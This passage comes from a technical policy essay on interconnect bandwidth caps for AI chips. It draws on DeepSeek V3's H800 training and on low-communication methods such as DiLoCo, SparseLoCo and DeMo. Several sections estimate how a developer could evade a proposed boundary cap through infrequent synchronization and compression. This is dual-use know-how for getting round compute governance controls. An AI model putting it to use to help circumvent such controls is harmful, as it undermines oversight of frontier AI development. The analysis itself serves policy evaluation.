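DeepSeek's figures suggest that the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth wasn't the bottleneck for V3. The engineers calculated that NVLink could deliver each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server in the time InfiniBand took to bring it there. V3 needs only about two per server, because it sends each token to eight experts across four servers. Usable NVLink bandwidth could therefore have fallen from 160 GB/s to about 100 GB/s before it slowed the expert traffic. An H100's faster links would have helped mainly by letting DeepSeek choose a different design, perhaps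 one with tensor parallelism.

DeepSeek had little bandwidth to spare on InfiniBand, but American rules didn't slow that network. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight 400-gigabit adapters in each server as compensation for the weaker NVLink, but NVIDIA's standard H100 servers have the same eight. The 600 GB/s threshold covered all of a chip's connections, including the one to its adapter, but the adapter needs only 100 GB/s, counting both directions. The threshold was therefore far too high to affect it.

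DeepSeek got around a limit on one network by relying on the other, InfiniBand. A chip-level cap should therefore limit both networks, either separately or through a total allowance low enough to constrain them together. If the rule had also cut InfiniBand bandwidth tenfold, traffic that already took about as long as the computation would have taken far longer, and V3 as DeepSeek designed it would have trained several times more slowly. DeepSeek might have found another design, but the H800 run provides no evidence that it could have.

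The run is nearly irrelevant to boundary caps, because DeepSeek didn't use DiLoCo or a similar method and its scale-out network ran at full speed. A single replica of 1,024 chips would have filled eight of the islands that Scher and Thiergart propose. Expert traffic would have crossed between islands at every mixture-of-experts layer, so the training as DeepSeek ran it would have been far too slow to be practical under such a cap.

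V3's training run was also too small to show that H800s could have handled the largest runs. It used less than a tenth of the compute that went into Llama 3.1 405B. V3 performed as well as it did largely because DeepSeek got more out of each FLOP, with a sparse model and careful choices of data and design. Interconnect caps can't prevent such efficiency gains.

Sources also disagree about how many chips DeepSeek has. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the export controls. NVIDIA replied that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used lawfully bought H800s.

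This matters a great deal for the claim that DeepSeek built a leading model with very few chips, because a company does much of its research before the final run and may do it on other hardware. It matters less for whether 2,048 H800s could train V3. The published step time, batch size, tokens per day and chip-hours are consistent with one another and imply an ordinary speed for the chip. Unless DeepSeek invented all these figures, the final run probably happened as described.

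### What DeepSeek says about bandwidth

DeepSeek's engineers call communication bandwidth a critical bottleneck in training mixture-of-experts models, and Zhao and colleagues describe the NVLink bandwidth lost to the restriction as significant. Much of their paper is a list of requests to chip makers. They want a separate processor to take over the communication work that now occupies the SMs, and a single system that joins the links inside a server with the links between servers. They also want chips to prioritize urgent traffic when several kinds compete for the same connection.

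DeepSeek also asked for chips that compress data in hardware. Its engineers had tried a logarithmic number format called LogFMT for the results that experts send back. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, a 10-bit version trained about as well as the usual 16-bit format, and it would have cut that traffic by more than a third. But the H800 is slow at logarithms, and converting the numbers could add 50% to 100% overhead to the exchange, so DeepSeek dropped the idea. If manufacturers build such chips, a cap fixed in bytes per second will restrict training less than it does now.

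The limit on the number of chips may have hurt DeepSeek more than the limit on the chips' interconnects. Zhao and colleagues write that the company designed its network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints." They don't name the policies, but American export controls are the obvious candidate. At the same speed per chip, 16,384 chips could have performed about 2.6×10^25 FLOP in the time V3 took, not far short of Llama's total.

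DeepSeek's later models need less bandwidth for the same amount of computation. By the rule from *DeepSeek-V4* described earlier, V3's experts perform about 4,096 FLOP for every byte they exchange. V4-Pro's wider experts perform 6,144, so it needs a third less bandwidth at the same computing speed. This may help explain why DeepSeek asked for better communication hardware in 2025 but advised chip makers a year later not to add bandwidth unconditionally. A chip-level cap that constrained V3's design would therefore constrain V4-Pro less on the same chips.

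A better natural experiment than DeepSeek's H800 training may not come soon. Chinese developers who obtain H200s under the January 2026 policy will have the full 900 GB/s of NVLink, so their training runs won't provide evidence of how well a chip-level cap works.

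## How does synchronizing less often reduce the traffic, and what does it cost?

DeepSeek's two replicas combined their gradients at every step over fast links. Replicas on separate islands under a boundary cap can't do that, so they exchange data only once every H steps. A longer interval cuts the average traffic in proportion, but the replicas' weights diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse.

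### Local SGD

The simplest method of this kind is local SGD. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. M replicas start from the same weights, and each takes H steps on its own text. Then every replica replaces its weights with the average:

w ← (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M) / M

With H = 1, this is the same as data parallelism, because averaging the weights after one step gives the same result as averaging the gradients before it. With a larger H, the replicas compute most of their gradients from weights that have already diverged, and averaging several good models doesn't necessarily produce a good one.

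The idea of synchronizing less often goes back to at least 1993. Google researchers used it in 2017 to train models on people's phones without collecting their data. Sebastian Stich's *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (2018) then proved that the method converges and presented it as a way to save communication. However, a 2021 study of image classifiers, described in *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), found that quality fell when 16 or more replicas went even 8 steps between synchronizations.

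### DiLoCo

Douillard and his coauthors at Google DeepMind kept the local steps but changed how the replicas merge their work. Each round starts from shared weights θ. Every replica takes H inner steps with AdamW and ends at its own weights θ_m. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, which each replica stores for itself and never sends. The replicas then average how far they have moved:

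Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

This average is the outer gradient. It isn't really a gradient, but DiLoCo uses it as one in an outer step with Nesterov momentum:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here v is a fading sum of earlier outer gradients, μ controls how slowly it fades, and η is the outer learning rate. DiLoCo uses μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the outer step would be plain averaging.

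Douillard, Feng and colleagues compared several outer optimizers and found that Nesterov momentum did best and plain averaging did poorly. They suspect that momentum is especially helpful when each outer gradient covers hundreds of steps. The equations suggest that it helps by speeding up movement in directions that persist across rounds, while random movements largely cancel out. If Δ stayed the same every round, v would settle at 10Δ and each outer step would be 7Δ, seven times as far as averaging would move the weights.

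In the main test, a 150-million-parameter model trained normally for 24,000 steps and then for 64,000 more with eight replicas that synchronized every 500 steps (H = 500), or 128 times in total. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism, which used the same total batch size and computation but communicated 500 times as much. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the loss, the average prediction error that training reduces.

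That comparison favors DiLoCo because the total batch, about 4 million tokens, was very large for a small model. A single replica that kept the original batch size and took eight times as many steps, and so eight times as long, reached 14.72 with the same amount of computation. DiLoCo therefore wasted some of its computation, as its inventors acknowledge.

The method tolerated bad connections well. When each replica randomly missed half its exchanges, perplexity rose by only 2.1%.

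### Average and peak bandwidth

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, sends each number in 2 bytes, takes 10 seconds per step and sets H to 100. A full set of changes is 200 GB, and each island exchanges one every 1,000 seconds. That averages 0.2 GB/s, or 1.6 gigabits per second, in each direction. Exchanging at every step would take 160 gigabits per second. These figures assume that an island sends its changes once and receives the merged result once, as it would with a central server or only two islands. An ordinary all-reduce among many islands needs nearly twice as much.

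In the original DiLoCo, the replicas stop training while they exchange data. With a link of 1.6 gigabits per second, they would train for 1,000 seconds and then wait 1,000 seconds for the data, so the chips would be idle half the time. Cutting the wait to 50 seconds would take a link of 32 gigabits per second, which would be unused for most of the run. Because a cap limits peak speed, it slows this kind of training even when it is set well above the average traffic.

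*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the effect for a model of Llama's size. With H = 100, the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing half the time fell from 126.5 gigabits per second to 2, a factor of 63. The bandwidth needed to keep them computing 95% of the time fell from 324 gigabits per second to 34, a factor of only about 9.5.

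### Streaming DiLoCo

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes that reduce average traffic and bring peak traffic down closer to the average.

First, they divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and sent the fragments in turn. The replicas still exchange each fragment only once every H steps. With H = 100 and two fragments, they exchange one at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. If the model in the example had 108 layers in fragments of three, the replicas would exchange about 5.6 GB every 28 seconds instead of 200 GB every 1,000 seconds.

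Second, the replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. The merged version arrives a few steps late, and each replica blends it with its own newer version of the same layers.

Third, they send each number in 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its exponent. The replicas still add the numbers in 32 bits to keep the sum accurate. In the example, this reduces the average traffic from 1.6 gigabits per second to 0.4. With an overlap of about three steps, a link barely faster than that would be enough.

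In their simulations, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep chips computing 95% of the time, for models from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. Ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. They also trained real models of up to 4 billion parameters and report about the same quality as ordinary training, but with only two replicas, which is the easiest case.

The original DiLoCo needs two-thirds more memory for weights and optimizer records than ordinary training does, because each replica also stores the last shared weights and the outer momentum. Streaming avoids most of the extra chip memory, because a replica can keep this data in the server's ordinary memory and bring in one fragment at a time. For a 100-billion-parameter model, this adds about 2% to the chips' memory use.

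The cap of 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart propose would still be a severe obstacle. Sending the example's 50 GB of 4-bit changes would take more than four and a half days, so the developer would have to raise H to about 40,000 steps to keep the chips busy. The longest interval in the original DiLoCo tests was 2,000 steps, with a 150-million-parameter model.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Both earlier versions make every replica wait for the slowest one. In April 2026, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their system divides the chips into independent groups called learners, each with its own replica. The learners don't exchange updates with one another directly. A central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors, merges their work:

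1. Each learner trains continuously and reports how many steps and tokens it has completed.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. The usual quorum is one.
3. It then waits a little longer, up to about one training step, so that more learners can take part. This grace window has to fit into time that the network would otherwise leave unused, so it doesn't delay training.
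4. The synchronizer collects the fragment from every learner that reported in time, gives more weight to those that processed more tokens, and takes the outer step.
5. It sends the result to the learners, which overwrite their own copies of the fragment and carry on.

The grace window was essential. In a test with two generations of Google's TPU chips, the system did useful work 84% of the time when it waited for all eight learners. A quorum of one without a grace window eliminated the idle time, but the model's average score on vision tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the window, the chips still had no idle time and the score was 37.0.

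The team also changed how the synchronizer merges updates. Outer gradients from different learners are nearly perpendicular, so averaging them across 16 learners produces a vector only about a quarter as long as each one. The new method averages the lengths and directions separately and then combines them. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6.

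The main tests used eight learners and 24 fragments. The learners exchanged one fragment per step, so H was only 24. The table compares average benchmark scores with those from ordinary data-parallel training.

| Model | Training tokens | Text: ordinary | Text: decoupled | Vision: ordinary | Vision: decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
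| Dense, 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| Dense, 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The text scores are nearly equal. The vision scores are slightly lower for all three dense models, a difference that could be real or due to chance. When the team trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens, the decoupled version scored higher on both text and vision. A larger mixture of experts, with 3.8 billion active parameters, also performed about as well as its ordinary counterpart. It could have done worse, because each learner can balance the load among experts only for its own text.

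In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers with one-second steps, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second at 16 bits per number and 0.84 at 4 bits. Both Decoupled DiLoCo figures look too low. At 4 bits per number, a 24th of the model is about 0.83 gigabits, and an all-reduce among eight sites sends 1.75 times that every second, or nearly 1.5 gigabits. Even at 1.5 gigabits per second, the saving is more than a hundredfold. Using 4 bits instead of 16 raised the loss by only 0.09%, although rounding to 2 bits ruined the model.

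The team also simulated the hardware failures, using on the order of a thousand real chips but removing and restoring them as if they belonged to a cluster of 1.2 million in which each chip failed once a year. Eight decoupled learners spent 88% of the available time on useful training. Ordinary training spent 58% if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and 27% if it couldn't. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, Douillard (2026) compares the 88% with the weaker baseline of 27%.

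In the test across regions, the team used real chips and links to train a 12-billion-parameter model, with eight learners spread over four parts of the United States. According to Douillard, the links between regions provided 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and training ran more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. It was also about as fast as decoupled training in a single data center. The team calls the comparison with conventional training somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

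For boundary caps, the absolute speed matters more than that comparison. Links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second are slower than the 25-gigabit threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, but at least 2,000 times as fast as Scher and Thiergart's cap.

### How the penalty changes with replicas and model size

Benchmark scores are too noisy to show small drops in quality, so the best evidence comes from the loss. Charles and colleagues trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with H = 30, tuning the learning rates and batch size in each case. They then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, using settings extrapolated from the smaller ones. The table shows how much DiLoCo's loss exceeded that of ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

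| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

(For four replicas at 4 billion parameters, the paper prints +0.18%, but the losses it gives, 2.230 and 2.224, work out to +0.27%.)

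Even a 1% difference in loss matters, because loss falls very slowly as models grow. In these experiments, ordinary training's loss was proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters, and computation grew with the square of N. At that rate, making up for the 1.1% penalty seen with eight replicas would take about 25% more computation, and making up for the 0.3% penalty seen with four would take about 6% more.

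The penalty clearly shrinks with model size up to 2.4 billion parameters, but the evidence beyond that is mixed. Separate curves fitted to the smaller models imply that DiLoCo with four replicas should overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters. But at 10 billion it was still behind, by at least as much as before. The extrapolated settings may have been slightly off, so this doesn't prove that the improvement has stopped. The curve for eight replicas crosses the one for ordinary training at roughly 10 billion parameters, but Charles and colleagues didn't test eight replicas at that size.

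DiLoCo with a single replica also beat ordinary training at every model size, although it saves no communication. Part of the method's good results must therefore come from the outer momentum, which a developer with fast links could use too. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo with eight replicas did about 1.5% worse than with one.

### How long can the interval be?

Studies disagree about whether larger models can go longer between exchanges. Charles and colleagues varied the interval between exchanges, H, from 1 to 300. Loss rose with H, except that H = 1 did worst, but the rise was slower for larger models. They conclude that large models can synchronize quite rarely.

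Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*. They work at Pluralis Research, which develops methods for training over ordinary internet connections. With eight replicas of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 10 billion training tokens, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 17.53. DiLoCo reached 18.65 with H = 100, 22.67 with H = 500 and 28.17 with H = 1,000. For a 160-million-parameter model trained on different text, raising H to 1,000 had made little difference.

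The length of the runs may explain much of this. Ten billion tokens was about 19,000 steps, so with H = 1,000 the replicas exchanged data only 19 times. The gap narrowed with more training. With H = 100, DiLoCo's loss was about 2.2% above that of ordinary training after 10 billion tokens and 1.6% above it after 30 billion. The outer learning rate may also have contributed, because Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues kept DiLoCo's original rate throughout, while Charles and colleagues found that the best rate rises with H.

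Frontier runs are much longer, so they could probably use intervals of several hundred steps with less loss of model quality than these figures suggest. In the original DiLoCo tests, on a run of 88,000 steps, perplexity was only 2.9% higher when synchronizing every 1,000 steps than when synchronizing every 50. But no result here supports an interval of tens of thousands of steps.

### What do the 2026 variants improve?

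Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues mainly reduced the time that replicas spend waiting. In their method, the replicas average the previous round's weights across the whole group in the background while they train. At the end of the interval, they pause briefly to average their latest outer gradients in random pairs, a technique called gossip.

In simulations with links of 200 megabits per second and H = 100, chips spent 53% of their time computing under DiLoCo and 66% under the two-part method. With background averaging alone, they never had to wait, which would cut the time to train on a trillion tokens from 29 weeks to 16. The resulting models were slightly worse than DiLoCo's. After 30 billion tokens, perplexity was 15.52 with DiLoCo, 15.60 with the two-part method and 15.91 with background averaging alone. The method doesn't reduce how much data replicas have to send, so it helps little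 under a cap too tight for the background traffic to finish on time.

*AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of exchanges by varying the interval between them. After each exchange, the software checks how far the replicas moved and how well their movements agreed. If the replicas are staying close enough, it tries a longer interval. This tends to happen late in training, when each step changes the weights less. The software also adjusts the outer momentum and learning rate to the length of the interval. Without this adjustment, the longer intervals made the model slightly worse than one trained with DiLoCo.

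For a 215-million-parameter model with eight replicas, AutoLoCo made 73 exchanges to DiLoCo's 100 and reached a lower validation loss, 2.784 against 2.802. Ordinary training still did better, at 2.723. In fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, AutoLoCo made 49 exchanges instead of 65 and got a better result, using 16 replicas of an 8-billion-parameter model on separate machines. Saving about a quarter of the exchanges is useful to a company paying for bandwidth, but it barely matters against a cap thousands of times below the bandwidth required.

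### From 8 replicas to hundreds

Someone trying to evade a boundary cap might need many more replicas than these experiments used. A run of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days would take about 90 of Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip islands, or about 18 Vera Rubin racks. Both figures assume one replica fits in each island. A run ten times as large would need ten times as many islands to finish in the same time.

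There is little direct evidence about such numbers of replicas. Douillard, Feng and colleagues tried up to 64 replicas with their 150-million-parameter model, but each added replica also brought more text and computation. Going from 8 replicas to 64 multiplied the computation by eight and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Douillard, Rush and colleagues saw slightly lower scores with 16 learners than with 8, though they expect larger models and longer training to help. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found a bigger effect. Going from 8 replicas to 16 with the same total batch raised DiLoCo's loss from about 2.2% to about 5.2% above that of ordinary training.

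Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo results, in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of model parameters and M is the number of replicas. Each doubling of the number of replicas raises the loss by about 0.8%. Extrapolated to 90 replicas, the formula gives a loss 5.4% higher than with a single replica. The developer would need nearly three times as much computation to make up the difference.

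That is a large extrapolation from data with at most eight replicas. It may be too pessimistic, because the formula leaves out the tendency of the penalty to shrink as models grow. But the results from Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, with a longer interval and less tuning, suggest that it may be too optimistic. Charles and colleagues also tried other formulas, and the one that best predicted results they had held back gives implausible results with many replicas, implying that beyond some number larger models would do no better than small ones. I would trust these fits up to perhaps 16 replicas and treat any figure for hundreds as a guess.

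Adding replicas also raises the bandwidth each one needs. According to the same authors' fit, the best total batch grows only as M^0.34, so with 90 replicas it is less than five times as large as with one. Each replica then processes about a twentieth as many tokens per step, so its steps are shorter and, for the same H, the exchanges come about 20 times as often.

Still, a threefold waste of computation is far less than the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want. Unless the penalty for many replicas is much worse than these fits suggest, most of a boundary cap's effect has to come from slow links.

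## How far can the exchanged updates be compressed?

A developer with slow links can also compress the updates in each exchange. In the best controlled test so far, replicas sent 59 times less data per exchange than 16-bit gradients would have required, and the model was almost as good. But compression saves less when replicas exchange updates rarely or when there are many replicas, and a tight boundary cap would force both conditions on a developer.

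### Three ways to shrink an update

Quantization uses fewer bits per number. Suppose a replica sends 0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.7, which take 64 bits at 16 bits each. If it rounds each number to the nearest of −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, two bits identify each one, and the message shrinks to 8 bits. Every number still needs at least one bit, so quantization alone can shrink a message of 16-bit numbers by at most a factor of 16.

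Sparsification sends only the largest entries. The replica might send just 0.9, plus two bits to show that it is the first of the four numbers. That takes 18 bits instead of 64. In a long list, the replica can leave out 99% of the entries, so sparsification can save much more than quantization.

Low-rank approximation compresses a matrix by exploiting patterns in it. In a 3×3 matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9), each row is a multiple of the first, so the replica can send the first row and the three multipliers, which is six numbers instead of nine. Real gradients are less regular, so the replica approximates them with the sum of several such patterns, and the number of patterns is the rank. At rank 32, a 4,096×4,096 matrix shrinks from 16.8 million numbers to about 262,000, a factor of 64.

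Published compression ratios are hard to compare. Measuring against 32-bit rather than 16-bit gradients doubles the ratio for the same result, and some ratios also include the reduction from exchanging updates less often.

### Error feedback

Sparsification by itself loses information permanently. Suppose the gradient for four weights is (4, 3, 2, 1) at every step and the replica sends only the largest entry. After four steps it has sent a total of 16 for the first weight and nothing for the other three, which will never change.

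Error feedback fixes this by saving whatever the replica didn't send and adding it to the next gradient:

| Step | Gradient plus saved amounts | Sent | Saved for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, for the first weight | 0, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 4, 6, 4, 2 | 6, for the second | 4, 0, 4, 2 |
| 3 | 8, 3, 6, 3 | 8, for the first | 0, 3, 6, 3 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 8, 4 | 8, for the third | 4, 6, 0, 4 |

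The fourth weight's saved amount is sent at step 7, when it has grown to 7. No part of the update is lost, though some of it arrives late. The method needs a new gradient for the same weights at every step, so it doesn't work for activations, as *Echo* (2026) explains.

Late updates can do some harm. *SCAPE* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 345-million-parameter model normally for 10,000 steps and then began sending only the largest 10% of gradient entries. With AdamW, the model quickly fell behind an uncompressed run and then slowly caught up. Large values arrived several steps late and disturbed the optimizer's running averages. The gap was much smaller with AdamS, a newer optimizer that handles noise better.

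Error feedback also needs memory for the saved amounts, which fill a buffer as large as the gradients, usually at 32 bits per number. For a model of Llama's size, this is 1.6 TB per replica, or about 13 GB on each of the 128 chips that together held a replica. Zheng and colleagues moved the buffer to the servers' ordinary memory over very fast links, but warn that this could be slower on other hardware. Several newer methods avoid the extra buffer by reusing memory the optimizer already needs.

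### DeMo

Error feedback dates to at least 2014, when researchers used it to train speech-recognition models with one bit per gradient entry. Deep Gradient Compression (2018) combined it with sparsification, and PowerSGD (2019) combined it with low-rank approximation. According to He and colleagues, Qsparse-local-SGD had combined local steps with both quantization and sparsification by 2019. But much of this work assumed plain SGD, which developers rarely use for language models.

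Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, compress the momentum, a fading sum of past gradients that many optimizers keep anyway. At each step:

1. Each replica adds its new gradient to its own momentum, without first combining gradients with the others.
2. It divides the momentum for each weight matrix into blocks of 64×64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform, a technique also used in JPEG images. This rewrites each block as a sum of 4,096 wave patterns of different strengths.
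3. It sends the strengths and positions of the k strongest patterns in each block.
4. It subtracts all or part of what it sent from its momentum. What remains does the job of an error buffer.
5. The replicas add up the patterns they receive, reverse the transform, and move every weight by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the result.

The transform matters because each wave pattern covers a whole block. A few patterns can change all 4,096 weights a little, whereas a few raw entries would change only a few weights. Without the subtraction, the replicas kept sending nearly the same patterns and the model trained badly.

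Peng and colleagues trained models with about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With k = 8, each chip training the smaller model sent 7.5 MB per step instead of 637 MB, a compression ratio of 85. With k = 16, the larger model's ratio was 44. Both baselines are 16-bit gradients sent at every step, so neither ratio includes any saving from infrequent exchange. The 7.5 MB works out to 12 bytes per pattern, but an 8-bit strength and a 12-bit position would fit in 2.5 bytes, which would raise the first ratio to about 400.

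DeMo's benchmark scores matched or beat those of ordinary training, but the team hadn't fully tuned the ordinary runs. In shorter tests with the smaller model, where the team did tune them fully, DeMo did worse than AdamW for the same number of steps. PowerSGD did slightly worse than DeMo. At rank 32, PowerSGD sent about 26 times less data on the steps it compressed than it would have without compression. Ranks below 16 substantially hurt performance.

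### SparseLoCo

DeMo still exchanges something at every step. SparseLoCo, from the company Covenant AI and researchers in Montreal, compresses DiLoCo's outer gradients instead, so it saves in both ways. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, describe each round as follows:

1. Every replica takes H steps with AdamW and computes its outer gradient.
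2. It shrinks its error buffer by 5% and adds the outer gradient to it.
3. In each 64×64 block of the buffer, it selects the largest entries, for example 128 of 4,096.
4. It rounds those entries to 2 bits each, sends them with their positions, and subtracts them from the buffer.
5. The replicas average what they receive and move the shared weights by that amount times a learning rate, with no outer momentum.

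Adding sparsification to DiLoCo worked poorly, with or without error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the outer momentum kept pushing the model in the directions of the few large entries. SparseLoCo replaces the outer momentum with the error buffer, which also carries past updates forward. The buffer also seems to make coarse rounding safer. Rounding to 2 bits per number ruined a model in the Decoupled DiLoCo tests, but SparseLoCo reached the same loss with 2 bits as with 32. With 1 bit, its loss rose from 2.70 to 4.79.

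The main test trained a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, using eight replicas. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo exchanged updates every 15 steps. The table shows how much data each replica sends, and both savings are relative to sending 16-bit gradients at every step.

| Method | Loss | Sent per exchange | Saving per exchange | Saving over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | none | none |
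| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 2.76 | 512 MB | 2 times | 30 times |
| DeMo, 0.78% of entries | 2.83 | 10 MB | 102 times | 102 times |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 2.70 | 17 MB | 59 times | 890 times |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of entries | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 187 times | 2,800 times |

The sparser version of SparseLoCo has a slightly higher loss, 2.79 instead of 2.69, but closing that gap would take roughly twice as much computation, according to the scaling relation that Charles and colleagues found for ordinary training.

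SparseLoCo also did well on a small mixture of experts, with a loss of 2.741 against 2.739 for ordinary training. This matters because mixtures of experts have the most gradient traffic relative to their computation. On a model with 2 billion parameters, with 16 replicas exchanging updates every 50 steps, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for ordinary training.

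### LoRDO

Some relatives of DiLoCo also synchronize AdamW's two running averages, which makes training more stable but triples the data in each exchange. LoRDO shrinks those averages with a low-rank approximation. In the main version that Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026), in *Lordo*, propose:

1. All replicas share a projection, a matrix that picks out r important directions for each weight matrix.
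2. At each local step, a replica projects its gradient onto those directions and updates the running averages in this smaller form. It saves the rest of the gradient in an error buffer.
3. It changes the weights using the small averages, and also adds a scaled-down copy of the full gradient.
4. Every 32 steps, the replicas average their weight changes and their running averages. They compute a new projection from the average weight change and convert the running averages to match it.

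The full gradient in step 3 lets the weights change outside the r chosen directions. Otherwise, the next projection would use the same directions again and the model would stop improving.

But this also means replicas have to send their weight changes uncompressed. In the largest test, on a 720-million-parameter model, the rank was 256 and the model's width was 2,048, so each running average shrank to an eighth of its full size. An exchange therefore took about 1.25 times as much data as one set of gradients. Jovanović and colleagues report about 25 times less communication than ordinary training, and about 10 times less than every-step training with a low-rank optimizer. Both figures include the savings from exchanging only every 32 steps, and assume the same number of bits per value throughout. DiLoCo with the same interval and no compression would communicate 32 times less than ordinary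 training, but it did worse than LoRDO in tests on smaller models.

LoRDO reached a perplexity of 10.41 with four replicas. Training that exchanged updates at every step with a low-rank optimizer reached 10.34, and ordinary training reached 9.85. A version that exchanged every 32 steps with full-size averages reached 9.98, so the low-rank approximation raised perplexity more than the infrequent exchange did. LoRDO does little to get around an interconnect cap, and its main advantage is that the optimizer's averages need an eighth of the memory.

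### Which savings multiply?

The bandwidth formula treats the interval H and the compression factor c as independent, but in practice they overlap.

Even within one message, the savings from sending fewer entries and using fewer bits for each don't fully multiply. SparseLoCo sends one entry in 32 and uses 2 bits for each instead of 16, but the compression factor is 59 rather than 32 × 8 = 256, because each entry also needs about 6.6 bits to show its position. The theoretical minimum for the position is 6.3 bits, so better encoding can't help much.

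The overlap between sparsification and local steps is larger. When replicas train alone for longer, their updates involve more of the weights, and they have to send more entries to keep the loss down. In the tests with the 512-million-parameter model and eight replicas, the best share of entries rose almost in proportion to the interval:

| Interval (H) | Best share of entries to send | SparseLoCo's loss | DiLoCo's loss | Entries sent per training step, on average |
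|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.76 | 0.21% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 2.78 | 2.81 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 25% | 2.82 | 2.87 | 0.25% |

At these settings, lengthening the interval from 15 steps to 100 doesn't reduce the number of entries sent. Positions take fewer bits when entries are denser, so total traffic would still fall by perhaps a quarter, but the loss rises by more than 4%. If a replica keeps sending 3.12% of the entries at an interval of 100, the loss rises to 2.96. Low-rank methods seem to have a similar problem, since long intervals hurt LoRDO more at low ranks in tests on a very small model.

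It is therefore wrong to multiply DiLoCo's 500-fold saving by SparseLoCo's 59-fold saving. The factor of 500 that Kryś and colleagues cite for low-communication methods matches the synchronization interval in the original DiLoCo tests, without compression.

Streaming combines well with compression because it spreads the same data over time. When Sarfi and colleagues sent a 1-billion-parameter model in three parts, peak traffic fell to a third and the loss didn't change.

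For a model of Llama's size, a SparseLoCo message with 3.12% of the entries would be about 14 GB. A 1 gigabit per second link could send it in under two minutes, the time Llama took for about 18 training steps, so a cap at that level would barely slow the sending. At 1 megabit per second, it would take 30 hours, or almost 18,000 steps. The longest interval between messages in the SparseLoCo tests was 250 steps, and the best result at that interval came from sending half of all entries.

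### Receiving updates from many replicas

Those times cover only sending. In an ordinary all-reduce, replicas add gradients together as they pass them on, so each one receives about the same amount of data however many take part. Sparse updates are harder to combine this way because each replica chooses different entries. In the simplest arrangement, each replica downloads every other replica's message, so the data it receives grows with the size of the group. With k = 32, a DeMo replica sends 1/128 as many numbers as in ordinary training, but in a group of eight it receives 1/16 as many. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and designed DeMo for a small number of data centers.

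A run of 10^26 FLOP might need about 90 islands. With that many, each replica in Sarfi's 512-million-parameter test would have to receive 89 messages of 17 MB, or 1.5 GB in total. An ordinary all-reduce would take about 2 GB, so compression would cut the incoming data by only about a quarter, although exchanging updates only every 15 steps would still reduce traffic.

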